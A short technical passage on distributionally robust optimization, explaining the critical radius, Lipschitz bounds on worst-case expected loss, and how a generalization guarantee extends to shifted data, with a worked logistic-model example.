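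The critical radius is the average distance from the data to the nearest input with the maximum loss, for the model in the family where this distance is smallest. Beyond this radius, the worst expected loss of some model equals the maximum loss, so the guarantee is uninformative for that model. At smaller radii, the Lipschitz constant limits how much the guarantee can overestimate the expected loss. If every loss in the family has Lipschitz constant $L$ and transport costs are plain distances, the worst expected loss exceeds the true expected loss by at most $L(\varepsilon+\alpha/\sqrt N)$, again with high probability and for large enough samples.

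Le and Malick's guarantee is about new data from the same distribution as the training data. To cover a shifted distribution at distance $r$ as well, one can add the inequality from duality. The expected loss on the shifted data is then at most

$$\text{training loss}+L\,(\varepsilon+r),$$

where $L$ is the loss's constant for changes in inputs and labels together. More training data allow a smaller $\varepsilon$, but they do nothing about $r$. For a logistic model with $w=(3,4)$ and fixed labels, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the bound on the logistic loss, however many examples the model has seen.
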